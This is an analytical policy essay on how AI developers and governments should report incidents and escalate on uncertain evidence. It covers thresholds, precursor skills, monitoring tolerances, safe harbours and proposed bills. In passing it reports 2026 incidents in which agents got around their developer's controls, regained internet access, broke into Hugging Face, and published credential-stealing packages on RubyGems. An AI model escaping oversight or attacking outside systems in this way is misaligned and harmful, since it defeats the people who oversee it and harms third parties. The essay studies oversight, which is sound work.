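One way to act without an agreed probability is to make escalation the default. OpenAI did this in August when it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level, and Anthropic has done it with its biology safeguards. The developer, which has most of the evidence, then has to show that the model isn't dangerous, and it gains nothing by skipping the tests.

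Treating a trigger as met when it can't be ruled out works best when a false alarm causes little disruption. Once Anthropic had built its biology safeguards, extending them to one more model was a modest step. If the only possible response were to stop using the model, the company would be under much more pressure to accept weak evidence that the threshold had not been met. It should therefore decide before testing what evidence would be enough. It can't require certainty, because no number of failed attempts to elicit a capability can prove that the model lacks it.

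In *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, Ortega (2025) applies the same idea to incidents. Before releasing a leading model, its developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument that the model does not pose an unacceptable threat. One claim might be that the model cannot help a technically skilled person with no security expertise to find and exploit flaws in realistic software. Any event that weakens such a claim would count as an incident, and the developer would have to report it to a government agency within 24 hours of discovering it.

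Under this definition, the developer only has to compare what happened with what it wrote. It doesn't need to know whether anyone suffered harm. If a user with no security training exploited a real flaw with the model's help, the developer would have to report it even if the user had permission and damaged nothing.

The weakness is that the developer writes the claims. A vague case is hard for any event to contradict, so an official would have to reject vague claims before release. Ortega designed the scheme for publicly released models, and it would need to be extended to cover an intrusion by an internal prototype, though he notes that developers could write such cases for internal use.

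### Earlier warnings and expiry dates

A developer can also set a lower level that triggers preparation, as Google DeepMind does with its alert thresholds. Apollo Research's *Precursory Capabilities* (2025) proposes choosing such levels by breaking a dangerous capability into the skills it requires. Under the proposal, developers would tell government institutes such as UK AISI when they first found one of these skills, before releasing the model. The institutes would warn one another and protect the information more strictly as models came closer to the dangerous capability.

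If a capability requires a particular skill, a model that lacks the skill cannot have the full capability, and testing for the skill is easier than testing for the capability. But experts misjudged which steps would be difficult in the laboratory trial with novices, and a person or a second model might supply the missing skill. A developer that relied on one precursor skill could miss a danger that arose in another way.

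A warning level must also leave enough time to respond. If a model family's score on a test rises by two points a month and new safeguards take four months to build, the warning level must be at least eight points below the threshold. If the score starts rising twice as fast, those eight points give only two months' notice. METR estimated that Anthropic's capability index has recently risen 1.9 times as fast as before, so warning levels from 2024 may now give about half the notice their designers intended.

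Even a correct decision not to escalate becomes less reliable over time, because users find better prompts and tools. Suppose a developer releases a model with a 2.6% chance of having a dangerous capability, and each month brings a 0.5% chance that someone discovers a way to unlock one. The combined probability passes 4.8% in the fifth month, though the model hasn't changed. The developer should schedule a new assessment before then, and hold it sooner if someone publishes a much better method.

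Arnold and Llerena relay an argument from METR and similar organisations that periodic reports on fixed dates also reduce the incentive to rush an assessment just before a release. The reports cover even internal models that are never released.

### A short notice before the full report

A developer that must explain an incident's cause in its first report will either report late or guess. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, reviewed reporting in nine industries, including aviation, nuclear power and medicine. They suggest that a phased duty may suit severe AI incidents, with the developer reporting soon after discovery and amending the report as its investigation progresses. Arnold and Llerena would require only a simple notice when a full report would interfere with stopping the harm. The details would follow once the incident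 was over or when officials asked.

Such a notice could give the time, the model, the outside systems it had reached and a list of what the developer did not yet know. OpenAI could have written one in minutes on 5 July, because it knew that an intruder had taken administrator control of a server and that it had not yet established the extent of the problem.

The notice also has to reach someone who can act on it. Wei and Heim describe the US Coast Guard's National Response Center, which takes reports of events as different as chemical spills and railway accidents and forwards each one to the right agency. That way, a company in an emergency doesn't have to work out which regulator is responsible.

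### Events that developers must always report

Under the World Health Organization's International Health Regulations, a country must report even a single case of smallpox, SARS or a new influenza that infects people. A doctor who identifies a case of smallpox does not have to estimate the chance of an epidemic. Under the rule, one case is already enough to justify a warning, because a missed case could do far more harm than an unnecessary report.

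Gomez and colleagues took this list as the model for their own grounds for immediate escalation. One of these, loss of developer control, is harder to recognise than smallpox, for which doctors have a laboratory test. Arnold and Llerena warn that "loss of control" and "deception" are difficult to prove. They think either should be enough to require a report, but neither should be necessary.

Unclear reporting categories can leave officials uninformed. In May 2026, OpenAI agents flooded RubyGems, a public registry of software packages, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* notes that OpenAI told the EU's AI Office about the Hugging Face intrusion but not about the RubyGems incident, and suggests that uncertainty about which incidents must be reported may partly explain why.

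For California, LawAI recommends a list of events that a developer can observe directly:

- someone accesses, changes or copies unreleased model weights without permission
- a model gets around its developer's controls
- a model carries out a cyberattack autonomously
- a model damages or disrupts critical infrastructure

Each would be reportable whether or not harm followed. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff knew that agents were using a software server to reach other machines. Under this list, the company would probably have had to report this two weeks before the agents reached Hugging Face, without first deciding whether the agents had deceived anyone or whether catastrophic risk had increased.

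LawAI's proposal would also stop the reporting duty from depending on how much compute was used to train the model involved, which currently matters for no good reason. SB 53 requires reports only for models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and the public doesn't know whether the main model in the July attack was above that figure. LawAI would have large developers report qualifying incidents involving any of their general-purpose models. The state's Office of Emergency Services could add new categories without waiting for the legislature.

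### Watching for a change in the rate

A list of events does not help with harm that is always present, such as the psychological distress of some chatbot users. Gomez and colleagues propose *tolerance-based monitoring*, in which an abnormal change in the rate or severity of the harm triggers escalation. Banks already monitor fraud this way. They expect some losses every month and escalate when losses exceed an agreed tolerance.

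The amount of data determines how small a change the monitor can detect. Suppose a monitor checks a random million ChatGPT users each week for mental health risk factors that OpenAI estimates 0.07% of users show. If the rate holds steady, it will find about 700 cases, and chance alone will rarely push the count above 780. The developer could set its tolerance at 0.078%. With a sample of only 10,000 users, the developer would expect seven cases and might see 15 by chance, so the rate would have to double before an alarm was good evidence of a real increase.

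A developer should compare each month's rate with a fixed baseline as well as a recent one. If it compares each month only with the one before and sets a tolerance of 10%, a rate that grows by 3% a month will never raise an alarm, although it will double in two years. A better detector can cause a false alarm, because it will find more cases even if users are no worse off. The developer should therefore run the old and new detectors side by side for a while before changing the baseline.

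Gomez and colleagues set out three steps for developers and officials: agree on categories of harm, collect data continuously instead of through occasional research studies, and only then set tolerances. A tolerance might cover a sudden spike, a sustained rise or a fixed level in one category. The order matters because OpenAI and Anthropic do not yet measure the same thing. Until developers do, they cannot have a shared baseline, and each will in effect choose its own.

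A shared baseline would also show whether a rise at one company was unusual or part of a wider trend. But companies would have to pool sensitive user data, at least as totals. And a baseline can make a bad situation look normal. If 500,000 distressed users a week is already too many, a system that reacts only to change won't trigger, so at least one of the tolerances should be a fixed limit.

### GovAI's seven recommendations

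In September 2026, after the summer's incidents, GovAI recommended that American states and the EU change their reporting rules in seven ways:

1. Require developers to report near misses.
2. Cover incidents during training, evaluation and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
4. Require more reliable ways of attributing actions to particular agents.
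5. Specify what data developers must preserve.
6. Try out safe harbours, which protect companies that report early and candidly.
7. Make developers plan how to fix failures, check that they do it, and share the lessons across the industry.

Near misses matter because they are much more common than disasters. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and less than 1% caused major harm. They also cite an estimate that near misses are up to 300 times as common as harmful events. An agency that hears only about disasters may therefore wait years to learn about a fault that has already caused hundreds of near misses. Wei and Heim report broad agreement in the research that people should not be punished for reporting their own near misses.

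The second recommendation would close a gap in the EU's rules that might let an attack by unreleased models alone go unreported. LawAI argues that the main model in the Hugging Face attack could not have triggered the EU reporting duty on its own, but that the duty covered the whole incident because it also involved GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released on 9 July.

Preserving data is a small burden compared with a pause, so it should start on much weaker evidence. LawAI suggests that California require developers to keep evidence of an incident for five years. The gaps in OpenAI's July records show that such a rule would need to cover timestamped tool calls, the agents' reasoning, network and identity logs, and a copy of any server made before engineers repair it. The rule would have to apply from the first serious suspicion, because a company that waits to confirm an incident may already have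 deleted the records.

In July, attribution failed both inside and outside OpenAI. Developers could give each run its own credential instead of a shared one, and keep a register linking each credential to a model and a responsible team. They could also attach an identifier to agents' outside traffic so a victim would know whom to call. An agent that steals credentials would defeat part of this, and criminals running a downloaded model would leave the identifier out. Attribution rules would therefore help most with accidents at developers that follow them.

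### Lessons from aviation's safe harbour

The best-known safe harbour is America's Aviation Safety Reporting System. Pilots and other staff send reports to NASA, which does not regulate airlines. NASA removes the names, and with some exceptions the aviation regulator cannot use the reports to punish anyone. The system has received more than two million reports since 1975, according to Wei and Heim.

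NASA also runs a railway version of its aviation programme, but it has done much worse. Only 23 of about 800 American railway companies joined, and some of those left because they thought it ineffective. Wei and Heim doubt that AI companies would be easier to recruit, because these companies compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share technical information. Aviation's regulator also runs some of its voluntary programmes with labour unions, which hardly exist in the AI industry.

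IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* suggests keeping companies in a voluntary scheme by having each pay a deposit before joining and get it back in stages as long as it takes part in good faith. For schemes run by a regulator, IAPS recommends protecting companies from legal liability arising from their reports. LawAI describes a milder form of this protection for Europe, in which the AI Office would treat developers that report all their incidents as acting in good faith and would focus on monitoring rather than penalising them.

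Protection for companies that report problems should not let a company that knew its controls were failing escape the consequences by reporting it. Wei and Heim found that systems designed for both learning and punishment are rare, because the two goals require opposite designs. They suggest separate systems, such as a confidential one for learning and another through which citizens' complaints can lead to audits. GovAI's proposal to run a pilot seems right given the record of the railways. The pilot would show whether AI companies report more when they have protection, which nobody yet knows.

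### Too many reports and too few assessments

Rules that act on weak evidence will produce many false alarms. If every case had a 4.8% chance of being real, 20 out of 21 escalations would be unnecessary. That is acceptable when a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, but only while people still take the alarms seriously. Once staff begin to dismiss them, they will miss real cases, as they would with a higher threshold, while still having to handle many false alarms. Wei and Heim warn that a reporting threshold can be so low that reports of little use overwhelm the agency.

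Narrower wording can partly reduce an excess of reports, but companies can exploit it. Some American states once exempted thefts of encrypted data from their breach notification laws, and companies then did not report breaches in which thieves had also taken the encryption key. Wei and Heim cite research by Kesari that found a 13.1% fall in consumer complaints about data breaches in states that closed the loophole. A better way to handle many reports is to vary the response. An agency could count minor near misses and track their rate, while a person reads every report of stolen model weights.

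Companies also object to the cost. Arnold and Llerena reply that laws can apply a light reporting duty to many events and keep their narrow categories for more burdensome disclosures. If OpenAI had to file a short report on each of the 80-odd losses of control in California's complaint, and each report took a full working day, the work would occupy one employee for about four months, a small expense for a company of that size. Investigating all 80 thoroughly would cost much more, but GovAI would require independent investigations only for sufficiently serious cases.

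The objection that officials could not use the reports they received is harder to answer. Arnold and Llerena accept that a report left inside a state agency with little authority brings most of the burdens of reporting and few of the benefits. They recommend more expert staff, help from outside auditors and wider sharing with other governments and with companies exposed to the same fault. A common format would also make reports quicker to compare, but Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, point out that no standards yet exist for reporting or analysing AI incidents. If a legislature creates a broad reporting duty without funding anyone to read the reports, they will mostly be used in later lawsuits.

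Finally, a developer may avoid looking for facts that would oblige it to act. Matias and Zhang think New York's law gives some companies a reason to avoid reporting, and they recommend making reports easier to file. That would help a company that is short of time, but not one that fears what it might find. SB 53's summaries of internal risk also let a developer avoid looking, because they cover only the assessments it chooses to make. LawAI proposes replacing them with quarterly reports on every category of catastrophic risk and on automated AI research, plus an update within 24 hours if a risk rises substantially above the level last reported. It would also require reasonable procedures for detecting incidents. Combined with a default that treats an untested threshold as met, these minimum duties would make avoiding an assessment more burdensome than doing one.

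### Requiring strong proof before the government acts

Some proposals put the burden of proof on the government. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, relaying reporting by Politico and Reuters, describes a draft federal bill that Anthropic privately offered members of Congress in October 2026. Under the draft, the government could block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control.

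Independent evaluators would have to tell the Department of Commerce about any such risk within 72 hours of completing an assessment. The department could then ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model, but no other agency could suspend the model. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes the proposal as an early draft and one of several competing proposals. Charlie Bullock of LawAI called it "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill in the House of Representatives.

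A high bar for blocking a model can be consistent with the cost rule, because a wrongful ban may cost a developer billions of dollars and a government could use the power to punish a company it dislikes. Anthropic has reason to worry about this. According to CNA, the Trump administration banned it from the Pentagon in February and forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June. If a false alarm is as harmful as a miss, the threshold for blocking a model is a 50% probability that the trigger has been met.

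Officials will find it hard to prove that a danger is "imminent" because they need to know who has access to the model, what those people intend and how soon they could act, which are the facts they are least likely to have. An 11.6% chance that a model could help with a biological weapon might justify strict safeguards, but officials cannot tell from it when anyone would make the attempt.

The Advanced AI Framework of June 2026 (Anthropic, 2026), the policy document behind the bill, listed several grounds on which an agency might seek fines or a ban on releasing further models. These included a developer's failure to complete the required reports and an outside evaluation that lacked the time or access to be reliable. The agency could therefore have acted because the evidence was inadequate, without proving that the model was dangerous. Under the October terms as reported, inadequate evidence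 would not be enough to block a model.

The framework would also make any theft of a covered model's weights reportable, even if no one is injured. But it keeps SB 53's deception category, including the requirement of materially increased catastrophic risk, so it would leave much the same doubt about the Hugging Face intrusion. According to Baker Botts, the bill would override some state laws on incident reporting and outside evaluation. If Congress passed it in that form, it could set a high standard of proof for blocking models while overriding state rules that let officials learn about a danger early.

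A court may also be too slow. The July agents regained internet access on 8 July and began breaking into Hugging Face on 11 July. An evaluator who finished an assessment on 8 July could have taken the full 72 hours to report and done so on the day the break-in started, and the department would still have had to approach a judge. For imminent catastrophic risks, Anthropic's framework suggested that the agency could impose a temporary restriction at once, which would end after a set period unless a court upheld it.
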